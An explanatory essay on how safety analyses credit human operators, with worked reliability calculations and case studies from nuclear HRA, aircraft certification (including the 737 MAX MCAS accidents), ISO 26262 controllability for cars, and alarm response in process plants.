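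SPAR-H is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose a reactor's operators must recognise a leak and start a backup pump. Stress is high and the problem is moderately complex, and each of these conditions doubles both starting probabilities. All other conditions are normal.

The probability of a failed diagnosis is 0.01 × 2 × 2 = 0.04, and the probability of a failed action is 0.001 × 2 × 2 = 0.004. The sum is 0.044, so the operators have a 95.6% chance of recovering.

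If the analyst also rates the operators' training as poor, SPAR-H multiplies the diagnosis figure by 10 and the action figure by 3. When three or more conditions are unfavourable, it also applies a correction that keeps the result below 1. The diagnosis figure becomes 0.4 ÷ 1.39, or about 0.29, and the action figure becomes about 0.012. The chance of recovery falls to roughly 70%. This one judgement makes the estimated chance of failure nearly seven times as high, so it matters a great deal whether different analysts would make the same judgement.

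In the International HRA Empirical Study, analysts used various human reliability analysis (HRA) methods to predict how 14 crews of licensed reactor operators would perform in a research simulator at Halden in Norway. The predictions gave some idea of which tasks would be hardest, but the estimated error probabilities for a single task often differed by a factor of ten or more, and some analyses missed the reasons why crews struggled. In a later American study, several teams applied the same method to the same tasks, and their answers still varied considerably.

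The simulator runs can't show which small probabilities are right, either. If all 14 crews succeed at a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19% at 95% confidence, so estimates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 are both consistent with the result. These methods are therefore better for finding out what makes a task difficult than for estimating a precise failure rate.

They also cover only tasks that someone has defined. An operator who hears an odd noise from a pump and has it repaired before it leaks doesn't appear in the analysis of leaks. If anything, the operator's work makes the pump look less prone to leaks than it is.

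### Multiplying miss rates

Analysts often have to combine a person's reliability with a machine's. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) considers a researcher who spots 80% of the hazards in a laboratory and an AI assistant that spots 70%. The researcher misses 20% and the assistant misses 30%, so Radpour estimates that both miss 6% of the hazards (20% × 30%).

This is correct only if their failures are independent, meaning that the assistant is no more likely to miss a hazard when the researcher has missed it. The general rule is:

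chance that both miss = chance that the person misses × chance that the machine misses what the person missed

With the same two miss rates, the true answer could be anywhere from 0%, if the assistant caught everything the researcher overlooked, to 20%, if it caught none of it.

THERP has formulas for this kind of dependence. Swain and Guttmann designed them for related human tasks, but applying them to Radpour's example shows how much is at stake:

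| Dependence | Chance the assistant misses what the researcher missed | Chance that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 6% |
| Low | 33.5% | 6.7% |
| Moderate | 40% | 8% |
| High | 65% | 13% |
| Complete | 100% | 20% |

A person's misses and a machine's can be dependent even if neither influences the other, because some hazards are harder to spot. Suppose half the hazards are easy to spot and half are hard. The researcher misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, while the assistant misses 10% and 50%. Their overall miss rates are still 20% and 30%. But they miss 0.5% of the same easy hazards and 17.5% of the same hard ones, which averages 9% instead of the 6% expected if their misses were independent.

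The operator and the automation may also rely on the same information. On the Jetstar flight, ice in the airspeed probes disconnected the autopilot and gave the captain a false reading at the same moment. A safety analysis that multiplied the autopilot's failure rate by the pilots' normal error rate would not have accounted for this shared cause.

People also change how they work when a machine helps them. Radpour warns that human and AI errors become correlated when people defer uncritically to the AI, but expects the errors to stay largely uncorrelated if the AI only advises or checks. That seems optimistic, given how many failures people missed in the complacency experiments. If the researcher starts to rely on the assistant and misses 50% of hazards instead of 20%, the two together miss at least 15%, even if their errors are otherwise independent.

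The safest approach is to measure how the person and machine perform together. Radpour cites clinical research in which diagnostic errors fell from 22% to 12% when doctors had AI support. Results like these already include the effect of any dependence between doctor and AI, so analysts don't have to assume the two are independent.

The errors can be much larger when the machine rarely fails. Suppose automation fails once in 10,000 hours and an analyst assumes that the operator misses 1 failure in 100. Multiplying these gives one unhandled failure in a million hours. If operators actually miss half of the failures, because they have little practice and aren't expecting one, the rate is one in 20,000 hours, which is 50 times higher.

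A machine's recorded reliability may already include the operator's help, too. In *HC2AS* (2018), an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Bishop described a funds-transfer system that had a software problem every day or so but never lost any money, because staff found and fixed each problem in time. Bishop remarked that a naive observer might give the computer all the credit. An analyst who took that record as the software's own reliability, then multiplied it by the staff's miss rate, would count the staff's contribution twice.

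## How aircraft certification relies on pilots

Aircraft manufacturers' analysts judge whether a trained crew could reasonably deal with a fault, and if so, they generally treat the crew's success as certain. Unlike nuclear analysts, they usually don't estimate the probability that an operator will fail. Treating the crew's success as certain is a form of operator credit, a reduction in risk or severity that analysts claim in a safety analysis because they expect an operator to act. This credit can determine how reliable the equipment has to be.

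### From a failure to a requirement

US regulation 25.1309 sets the main safety requirement for the systems of large transport aircraft, and Europe has a closely matching rule. The FAA's Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes one acceptable way to comply with the US rule.

The work starts with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what each system does and how it could fail, and judge how bad the result would be. Consider a system that automatically moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that helps to hold the nose at the right angle. The system could stop working, or it could move the stabiliser when it shouldn't. Each of these is a failure condition, and the engineers assign each to one of five classes. The lowest class has no effect on safety and no limit on how often it may occur. The other four are:

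| Class | Effect on the aircraft and passengers | Effect on the crew | Highest allowed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Slightly more work | About 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Significantly more work | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Too overloaded or distressed to do their tasks reliably | About 1 in 10 million |
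| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation | About 1 in a billion |

A catastrophic condition must also not result from a single failure, so its frequency isn't the only test.

These limits date back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of them. That gave a target of one in 10 million hours for all systems together. They later assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic conditions and divided the target equally among them, which gave one in a billion hours for each. The FAA has kept the figure because it considers the resulting safety record acceptable. But the calculation separates accidents caused by systems from all others, and an accident in which a system fails and the crew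 mishandles the failure doesn't clearly belong to either group.

The severity classes depend partly on the crew. A failure can be classed as hazardous simply because it overloads the pilots so much that they can't be relied on. An engineer who rates a failure just below hazardous is therefore making a judgement about the pilots as well as the equipment.

### How an expected response lowers the class

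When analysts choose a class, the FAA lets them treat the crew's ability to recognise a failure and act on it as an "alleviating factor". Suppose the automatic stabiliser system pushes the nose down when it shouldn't, and the aircraft will crash unless someone stops it. The class depends on whether the analysts expect the pilots to do so:

| | No credit for the crew | Crew expected to stop it with significant extra work |
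|---|---|---|
| Class | Catastrophic | Major |
| Highest allowed frequency | 1 in a billion flight hours | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| May a single failure cause it? | No | Yes |
| Usual analysis | Detailed analysis of this condition | Often a design review and a good service record, if the system resembles existing ones |

The credit lets the fault happen 10,000 times as often. It can also remove the need for a second sensor, and it affects how rigorously the manufacturer has to develop the software.

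If a fault occurs once in 100,000 hours and the aircraft crashes whenever the crew fails to handle it, crews can fail no more than once in 10,000 times to keep crashes within the limit of one in a billion hours. The manufacturer doesn't have to show that crews are this reliable. At SPAR-H's starting rate for a failed diagnosis, 1 in 100, the aircraft would crash once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the limit. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because SPAR-H was designed for reactor operators rather than pilots, and many aircraft systems fail less often than their class allows.

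The FAA sets some limits on the practice. It says crew action shouldn't replace appropriate system design, and it tells analysts to consider what would happen if the crew did nothing or responded late. If the consequences would be severe, the manufacturer may have to meet further requirements for warning the crew and evaluating their response.

### When the FAA allows credit

Paragraph 5.3.5 of the circular covers failures that a design can tolerate only if someone responds. The FAA expects the manufacturer to verify three things:

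- The aircraft really does give the indication that the crew needs, whatever the cause of the failure, the phase of flight or the operating conditions.
- The crew will recognise it.
- The crew can reasonably be expected to complete the necessary action successfully and in time.

Engineers, pilots and human factors specialists make these judgements together, and complicated cases may need a simulator or flight test. If they consider the indications recognisable and the workload not excessive, the analysis can treat the corrective action as "satisfactorily accomplished". Otherwise the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

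Paragraph 8.2 adds that the action must not require exceptional skill or strength, or interfere with other safety-related work. The manufacturer must also make sure the flight manual contains every crew action it used to lower a class. This rule puts some assumed duties in writing, but the manual can still omit the work of noticing and diagnosing the problem.

The FAA says it doesn't currently consider quantitative assessments of crew errors feasible. Analysts' estimates in the Halden simulator study disagreed widely, which gives the FAA's view some support. A manufacturer could also pick a favourable error rate to avoid fixing a poor design. But an analyst who assumes the crew will respond correctly has in effect set the crew's error rate at zero, which is surely too low. A rough range of error rates would at least show which designs depend on near-perfect pilots.

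Analysts do include crews in their arithmetic when pilots check for hidden faults. Suppose an aircraft has a main pump and a backup, each fails once in 100,000 hours, and losing both would be catastrophic. The backup gives no warning when it fails, so the pilots test it before the first flight of each day. If the aircraft flies 10 hours a day, a failure can stay hidden for up to 10 hours:

chance that the backup has already failed = 10 ÷ 100,000 = 1 in 10,000

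chance per hour of losing both pumps = 1 in 10,000 × 1 in 100,000 = 1 in a billion

This just meets the limit. If crews skip the test and the failure stays hidden for 1,000 hours, the chance of losing both rises to 1 in 10 million per hour. The FAA accepts credit for such checks when crews perform them correctly, but it prefers automatic monitoring where practical.

Its allowance for obvious failures comes closer to accepting an implicit safety contribution. Analysts may use experienced judgement to assume that people will discover such failures during normal operation or maintenance, even when finding them isn't the main purpose of the work. For example, a pilot walking to the cockpit might notice fluid dripping from a wing. The assumption is reasonable, but nobody has to record who will notice the leak or where they will be standing, so an airline that later changed those people's work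 might not realise that the safety analysis had relied on it.

### Equipment that crews can use and correct

Regulation 25.1309 mainly covers equipment failures and the crew's response to them, whereas 25.1302 covers how equipment should help crews recover from their own mistakes. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has its own version of 25.1302, with a similar intent to the American one. According to EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, regulators used to approve cockpit systems under more general requirements, with little guidance on crews' limitations and errors.

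The rule requires cockpit equipment that trained pilots can use to perform all their tasks safely. As far as practicable, the equipment must also let pilots manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make in service. A pilot might turn a knob the wrong way or move the flap lever one notch instead of two. A display of the selected setting gives the pilot a chance to notice and correct the mistake.

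*Installed systems and equipment for use by the flight crew* (2018), from CATA, a group of certification authorities, reports that the authorities interpreted the rule differently even though they had harmonised the wording of both the rule and its guidance.

There are also four exclusions, for malice, recklessness, violence or duress, and skill-related errors in flying the aircraft by hand. A regulator can't expect a cockpit display to make up for every clumsy movement of the controls, but the last exclusion matters when automation suddenly hands control to pilots who have not been flying the aircraft.

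### The assumption that disconnecting is safe

Many automated systems, including autopilots, disconnect when they meet conditions they can't handle. In 2018, Alves and colleagues at Honeywell and SRI International found an implicit assumption in this practice that giving control back to the pilot is safe. They wrote that functional hazard assessments and the later system safety assessments mostly don't address this assumption. This is an expert judgement about common practice, and they give no count of assessments to support it.

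One likely reason for the gap is that autopilots are designed to disconnect in some situations, such as when their airspeed readings disagree. Engineers who work through a list of functions and ask how each could fail may therefore spend less time on what happens when the autopilot disconnects as intended. They may also assess the loss of airspeed readings, the loss of the autopilot and the change in flight controls separately, although a crew can face all three in the same second.

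On Air France 447, the pilots lost control while flying by hand after exactly this combination. The rule in 25.1302 also excludes errors in hand flying, so an engineer could comply without examining the mistakes that pilots seem especially likely to make just after a disconnection. The assumption is harder to defend for proposed single-pilot airliners, because the only pilot may be busy with something else.

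Testing how crews respond when the automation disconnects would be fairly simple in principle. The manufacturer could list each condition that causes a disconnect, then simulate it for unprepared crews along with everything else that would go wrong at the same time. Boeing's assessment of the 737 MAX shows the danger of leaving out those other problems.

### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, in redesigned housings. Boeing found that the engines and housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser to bring the nose down. MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up. A high reading from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors was enough to trigger it. Pilots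 could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed Boeing's assessment of MCAS in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). According to the review, Boeing classified the hazard of MCAS moving the stabiliser by its full amount when it shouldn't as "major" in normal flight. After Boeing changed the design in March 2016 to improve handling near a stall at lower speeds, pilots evaluated the hazards again in a simulator, and the classification stayed the same.

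Four of Boeing's assumptions concerned the pilots:

1. They would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it by moving the flight controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
2. Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
3. They would act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, for example by re-trimming the aircraft.
4. They would follow the procedure they had memorised for dealing with the failure.

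Boeing made these assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. In a guide to flight testing, for example, the FAA told manufacturers to assume that a pilot would relieve such forces immediately. The weakness therefore extended beyond one company or aircraft.

Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator. Engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, and the test pilots saw the trim wheel turning beside them, felt the control column get heavier and saw the nose drop. But the engineers didn't simulate a cause, such as a false angle-of-attack reading, which would also have set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two pilots' airspeeds and altitudes disagreed. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to evaluate the response to the movement regardless of its cause. The test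 could show that pilots were able to stop a runaway stabiliser when that was their only problem.

#### Three flights with the same fault

The first crew to face the fault in service recovered. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The stick shaker started as the aircraft lifted off and continued for the whole flight. After the flaps came up, MCAS pushed the nose down several times. The crew trimmed it back up each time, then noticed that the aircraft was trimming the nose down automatically. The captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. He switched it back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and disconnected it again. The crew worked through three checklists and trimmed the aircraft by hand until they landed.

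After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light for the system that controls how heavy the column feels. The NTSB's account of this conversation doesn't include the repeated nose-down movements or the switches that had stopped them. Indonesian investigators later concluded that the aircraft's log also didn't mention the continuous stick shaker or the runaway stabiliser procedure. The record therefore omitted the crew's most valuable contribution, and the mechanics and the next crew lacked information they could have used.

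The same aircraft took off as Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October with different pilots. They countered the first two nose-down movements and then extended the flaps, which stopped MCAS from operating for almost two minutes. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots kept trimming the nose back up but didn't fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

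On 7 November the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. The new text described the signs of a false angle-of-attack reading and required pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had the same kind of fault, with one sensor reading 59 degrees higher than the other. The crew discussed the switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling back on the column. The flight recorder showed two short electric trim movements about half a minute before impact, which suggests that someone had switched the trim back on. MCAS acted again five seconds later, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

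None of the three crews, including the one that recovered, responded as Boeing had assumed. That crew took several cycles to recognise what was happening, while also dealing with a stall warning and conflicting instrument readings. The captain also took a risk by switching the trim back on, although doing so helped to show what was wrong.

Three flights are too few to establish a failure rate, but they are hard to reconcile with very reliable crews. If crews failed to handle this fault 1% of the time, the chance of at least two failures in three flights would be about 3 in 10,000. This calculation assumes that no other crew had met the fault and recovered without anyone hearing about it, but the first flight shows that this could happen.

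The NTSB's main finding was that Boeing's assumptions didn't adequately account for how several simultaneous alerts could affect the pilots. Someone could argue that the pilots were at fault instead, since a procedure existed and worked on the first flight. The NTSB accepts that training, operations and pilots' experience can all affect a response, but it cites general agreement in the industry that designers should limit the consequences of human error. The NTSB's position seems stronger. Better training might have helped, but Boeing had used the expected response to justify the "major" classification, and the regulations didn't forbid relying on one sensor for a condition in that class.

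### What the reforms make explicit

The NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations in September 2019. In three on existing designs, it asked the FAA to require Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX, considering all the alerts that could accompany a fault, to require other manufacturers of large aircraft to do the same, and to tell foreign regulators about the problem. In two others, it asked for robust methods of validating assumptions about pilots, and for rules and guidance that incorporate those methods. In the last two, it asked for design standards for systems that show pilots which action to take first when several alerts appear, and then for a requirement to install such systems.

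The 737 MAX began returning to service in late 2020 with a revised MCAS. The new version compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and can't overpower a pilot who pulls back on the column. This is the most convincing of the repairs because safety now depends less on how quickly pilots recognize a malfunction.

The guidance has changed less. The FAA's 2024 circular replaced one from 1988, partly because Congress had told the agency to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times. It adds that the number of failure conditions may affect how the crew performs. This addresses part of what the NTSB wanted. But specialists still decide whether a response is realistic, the FAA still considers it infeasible to estimate error rates, and an expected response can still lower a failure's severity class. According to the NTSB,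 a joint study by the FAA and industry reported in 2002 that no methods existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

#### Validating the assumptions

EASA went further in 2022 by proposing a method for validating the assumptions about the crew in a functional hazard assessment. FlightGlobal reported the agency's observation that most manufacturers "do not conduct any systematic and structured activity" to show that these assumptions are valid. The proposal divided the crew's response to a failure into recognising it, interpreting it and acting on it, and called for a documented process that leaves traceable evidence. According to ifairworthy's summary, *Human Factors Consideration in Aircraft and System Functional Hazard Assessments*, the proposal also included criteria for how closely to examine each assumption.

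EASA's *Certification Memoranda Overview* (2024) lists a final memorandum on crew assumptions, published in May 2023. If manufacturers follow the approach in the proposal, their assessments will at least include the work of noticing and diagnosing a fault. Manufacturers will still start from failure conditions someone has thought of, so the method can't easily reveal what pilots do to keep a failure from developing.

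A second memorandum, published in August 2024, covers aircraft already in service. As EASA proposed it, manufacturers would analyse reports of crews behaving differently from what certification had assumed. This could correct an assumption before it causes an accident, provided that somebody files a useful report. A full account of the first Lion Air flight would have been ideal, but the captain's account would have been much less useful because it described the alerts and left out how the crew had saved the aircraft.

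#### Analysing crew errors

The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), a trade group, concluded after the accidents that industry had no known guidance on how to carry out a human error analysis. It published a method in GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024). A functional hazard assessment starts with a failed function, while this analysis starts with a task and a mistake:

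1. A team that includes human factors specialists, pilots, system designers and safety engineers breaks the crew's work into tasks.
2. The team identifies likely errors in each task, such as changing the vertical speed when the pilot meant to change the altitude.
3. It judges how severe each error would be without any protection, using the FAA's classes.
4. It identifies features that would help the crew avoid, notice or correct the error, and judges the severity again.

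The method can find errors that are too rare to turn up in a few simulator sessions. Testers who deliberately provoke an error may also make the pilots expect it, which is less of a problem in a paper analysis. For normal flight, GAMA recommends accepting an error only if its remaining effect is no worse than major.

It recommends no such limit for errors that pilots make while dealing with a failure, because the failure may already be hazardous and a crew error can't make it less severe. That is logical, but it leaves the manufacturer without a clear threshold for the situation the 737 MAX crews were in. Unless the analysts specify otherwise, the method also assumes trained and rested pilots and an aircraft with no existing faults. It recommends assessing one error at a time, although in a real emergency one mistake can easily make the next more likely. GAMA, like the FAA, tells manufacturers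 to assume that no validated method can reliably predict error probabilities.

Test results also depend on which pilots take part, because a professional test pilot may recognise a fault that an ordinary airline pilot would miss. GAMA's *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025) treats involving representative users as a core practice. A representative group makes the results more credible, although pilots in a simulator usually expect something to go wrong.

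#### Standards still in development

Busy engineers might overlook these analyses if they remain separate from the main safety assessment. SAE International's S-18H group and an equivalent group at EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, are working on human factors in safety analysis. EUROCAE's *WG-63 SG-2* lists a draft report called *Human Considerations for Functional Hazard Assessments*, with a target publication date of June 2026. Its title suggests that the work addresses the right stage, because assumptions about pilots shape a design most when engineers first choose the severity class. However, a report is weaker than a requirement, and regulators would have to decide whether to expect manufacturers to use it.

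Machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data, complicates the same assumption. EASA's 2024 guidance covers systems that assist a person or share work with one, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. It calls for manufacturers to describe how the person and the system divide authority, and to give users explanations they can act on. In November 2025 EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA's approach makes the division of work clearer than many older assessments did, but it still relies on the person to notice when the system is wrong. A learned system can give a wrong answer while every component works normally, so a conventional warning may have no failure to detect. Before claiming credit for the pilot, the manufacturer would need to show what in the cockpit would reveal the error, and that pilots notice it in time.

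## How cars, process plants and nuclear reactors credit operators

Engineers in other industries also claim operator credit, but they limit it more visibly than aircraft manufacturers do. Carmakers estimate what share of drivers could avoid harm. Engineers at refineries and chemical plants usually assume that an operator will fail to deal with an alarm at least one time in ten. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, compares the time operators need to act with the time they have.

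| | What analysts put in | What credit they get | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Severity of the harm, how often the situation arises, share of drivers who could avoid the harm | Usually one or two steps off the required integrity level | Expert judgement, sometimes tests with drivers |
| Process plants | Frequency of the initial fault, chance that each protection fails | Usually no more than a tenfold cut in accident frequency | An independent alarm, enough time, written steps, drills |
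| US reactors | Time available, time the crew needs | The safety analysis may rely on the action | Task analysis and simulator trials |

### Controllability in cars

ISO 26262, the international standard for electrical and electronic faults in road vehicles, has engineers rate each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability is how likely people, mainly the driver but also passengers and pedestrians, are to avoid harm once a fault has created the hazard.

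| Class | Meaning | Drivers or other road users who can usually avoid harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically all |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. Level D requires the most rigorous development, and below level A the manufacturer's ordinary quality management is enough. Engineers look the level up in a table, but above C0 it depends only on the sum of the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, so changing the controllability class by one changes the level by one.

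#### One hazard, two drivers

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, published an analysis of automated lane centring, which steers a car to keep it in its lane. In one hazard it covers, the system is on but doesn't steer enough, so the car drifts off a divided highway at 100 to 130 km/h and hits something solid. The crash could kill someone, and cars spend more than 10% of their operating time in these conditions, so the hazard gets the highest ratings for severity and exposure.

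| | Attentive driver | No attentive driver |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S3 | S3 |
| Exposure | E4 | E4 |
| Controllability | C1 | C3 |
| Sum | 8 | 10 |
| Required level | B | D |

The analysts chose C3 for the inattentive driver. For the attentive driver, they reached level B, which corresponds to C1 if severity and exposure stay the same. They were in effect assuming that at least 99% of attentive drivers would steer back in time.

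A car with no driver also ends up at level D. Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on rating controllability at automation levels 4 and 5. They assumed C3 because some of these vehicles may not have a steering wheel or pedals.

The required level affects how rigorously the manufacturer develops and tests the system, and how reliable the hardware has to be. The standard's usual targets allow a dangerous random hardware failure about once in 100 million hours at level D and once in ten million at level B. Crediting an attentive driver therefore allows these failures to be ten times as frequent, whereas aviation analysts who lower a failure from catastrophic to major allow it to be 10,000 times as frequent.

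The assumption about the driver still matters. If 1% of drivers fail to correct the fault, a level B system that just meets its hardware target causes harm once in a billion hours. If half of them fail, it causes harm once in 20 million hours, five times the rate for a level D system with no one to correct the fault.

NHTSA's analysts did not credit attentive drivers with controlling every fault. They gave a D rating to lane centring that actively steers the car out of its lane, even when the driver is attentive. They assumed no limit on how hard the system could steer. Limiting the steering force would give the driver a more realistic chance of overriding the system, and might justify a lower level.

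#### Evidence for the rating

NHTSA's analysts used the attentive-driver rating only for systems whose design keeps the driver engaged, because several reports described drivers misusing systems that required constant supervision, despite warnings in the owner's manual. One study they cite found that an inattentive driver may start to steer about 0.7 seconds after a sound or vibration. Other studies suggest that the driver's attention takes about ten seconds to return to the road. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 20 metres in 0.7 seconds and 300 metres in ten seconds.

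A manufacturer can test controllability with ordinary drivers, but the standard doesn't require much evidence. Its guidance suggests that 20 valid test runs can support a C2 rating if the driver succeeds in all of them. At 95% confidence, 20 successes show only that at least about 86% of drivers can cope, while C2 requires at least 90%. Showing 90% would take 29 successes in a row, and showing the 99% needed for C1 would take 299. The guidance accepts that a test that large may not be feasible, so C1, which gives the manufacturer more credit than C2, may rest on expert judgement.

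*Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), published by Protean Electric, which makes in-wheel motors, identifies controllability as the critical factor in determining the level. The paper also notes that the standard gives examples of how drivers might avoid harm but is less clear about how to build the evidence for a rating. Two companies could therefore assign different levels to the same hazard while both following the standard.

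#### The implicit controllability pitfall

A controllability rating can stay in force after the driver has gone. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, describe how this can happen when a company adds self-driving equipment to an existing vehicle:

1. The original manufacturer rates a fault on the assumption that a competent driver will deal with it.
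2. The rating lowers the integrity level of the brakes, steering or some other component.
3. Another company installs equipment that replaces the driver.
4. That company relies on the component's compliance with the standard, but nothing in the new vehicle does what the driver would have done.

For example, Brewer and colleagues rated the sudden loss of power steering assistance at level B for a car in which the driver can still turn the wheels mechanically. But automation may steer through the same electric motor that assists the driver. If that motor fails, the automation loses its only means of steering, and no driver is there to turn the wheel.

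Some assumptions are harder to spot because they depend on other equipment as well as the driver. Brewer and colleagues rated unwanted sideways movement level B when the brakes cause it and level D when the steering does. They reasoned that a driver whose brakes pull to one side can still correct it with working steering. A company that sees only the brakes' level B rating can't tell that it depends on someone steering.

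Koopman and colleagues list other things that vehicle designers expect drivers to do, such as pressing the brake pedal harder when power assistance fails, controlling the car after a tyre bursts, choosing a path after debris shatters the windscreen, and stopping by starlight after the headlights go out. These are mostly implicit safety contributions for the driver, since no one gives drivers a list. The original engineers may have written some of them down, but the company automating the driving often can't see those documents.

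They recommend that the company obtain or reverse-engineer the assumptions, then either show that its automation can do what the driver would have done or make a different safety argument. If the assumptions are unavailable, the company should analyse how each component could fail and treat any defect reported in similar production cars as possible. This would catch many known problems, but would be less useful for faults that drivers routinely handle without reporting.

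#### Monkhouse's proposal for shared control

Controllability is also hard to rate when a driver and automation share the work. One class from C0 to C3 doesn't show which parts of the job the driver is doing or what the driver needs to know. Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, argues that engineers need to extend the notion of controllability to cover shared control. Her proposal has three parts:

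- A model of the vehicle and a list of the competencies that driving requires, from planning a journey to controlling the car. Engineers use them to describe how an automated feature behaves and whether the driver or the feature is responsible for each competency.
- A hazard analysis that uses the model to look for ways in which shared control could become unsafe.
- A standard pattern for arguing in a safety case that the manufacturer has dealt with the causes it found.

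For lane centring, such an analysis could treat steering, watching the road and noticing that the system has switched off as separate tasks. Engineers could then check each task individually, whereas a C1 rating would cover all three together. This approach takes more work, and Monkhouse identifies the growing size of safety analyses as a problem.

She tried the method on features with different levels of automation, including a highway assistant and an automated lane-keeping system. Engineers from Oxbotica, a self-driving software company, worked with her on a highly automated vehicle. She describes the result as a proof of concept that needs further testing by working engineers. Her case studies show that the analysis is feasible, but not that it makes cars safer.

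### Alarm response in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants often have several layers of protection against accidents. The normal control system keeps levels, pressures and temperatures within limits. If it fails, an alarm may prompt an operator to act, and a separate automatic system may shut the process down. The international standard IEC 61511 covers these separate safety systems.

Engineers use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to decide whether the layers of protection are enough. They estimate how often an initial fault occurs and multiply that frequency by the chance that each layer fails. An operator's response to an alarm can count as one of the layers.

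An operator's response to an alarm is usually assumed to fail at least 10% of the time, so it can reduce accident frequency by no more than a factor of ten. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, treats a response within this limit as a low-integrity safety function. A company may claim a larger reduction, but the response then counts as part of a safety instrumented system under IEC 61511. The stricter requirements apply to the whole chain, including the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the valve or switch the operator uses.

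The 10% failure rate matches the lower limit of C2 for cars and is far more cautious than aviation's assumption of certain success. But HSE's guidance doesn't cover how reliable an operator is at a particular task, because such estimates need expert judgement and are open to error. The method sets stricter limits on how much credit a company can claim for an operator than on how the company justifies that credit.

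#### Independence, time and training

An operator gets no credit for correcting a problem if the failure that caused it also defeats the response. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, an article on Control.com, states that the person responding must be different from the person who caused the initial event. According to The Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, the alarm also shouldn't share hardware, such as sensors or communication networks, with whatever caused the problem.

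The consultancy Process Improvement Institute (2026) analysed a plant that feeds liquid from large spherical tanks to its pumps. Operators have to switch tanks before one runs low, and the hazard was that they would fail to do so in time. The consultants gave no credit for the ordinary level display and low-level alarm, because using them was already part of the task that had gone wrong. A second alarm, driven by the safety system's own level sensor, could count as a protection layer. It would leave operators more than 60 minutes to switch tanks, and the consultants recommended describing the response in a troubleshooting guide.

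The operator also has to finish within the time available, which process engineers call the process safety time. An hour is plenty of time to switch tanks, but the margin shrinks if the operator has to find a colleague, walk to a distant valve and turn it by hand. The Process Improvement Institute (2011) adds that the operator has to be physically able to perform the action.

The remaining conditions are a clear alarm, written steps and a trained operator. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* recommends testing the response through alarm drills and simulations. As with the driver tests, 29 successes in a row would support a failure rate of no more than 10%, at 95% confidence. The drills could still understate the failure rate if operators knew they were coming.

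Not every company collects this evidence. In *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, Stack and Delanoy report from Dow Chemical that teams often find it hard to judge whether they are claiming the right credit. Stack and Delanoy developed a tool that draws on human reliability analysis to make these judgements more consistent.

#### Working out the frequency

Suppose a level controller on a petrol tank fails once in ten years. If nothing else intervened, one such failure in 20 would lead to an overflow, a fire and a death. This gives:

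0.1 failures a year × 0.05 = 0.005 fatal accidents a year, or one in 200 years

The company's limit is one in 100,000 years, so the protection layers have to reduce the frequency by a factor of 500. An automatic shutoff would have to provide all of it if the company claimed no credit for an operator. That requires safety integrity level 2, which covers reductions of 100 to 1,000 times. With the usual credit for an alarm response, the shutoff only needs to provide a factor of 50, which falls within the cheaper level 1:

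0.005 × 0.1 (operator fails) × 0.02 (shutoff fails) = 0.00001 a year, or one in 100,000 years

The plant now meets its limit exactly, but only if the operator is as reliable as the company assumed.

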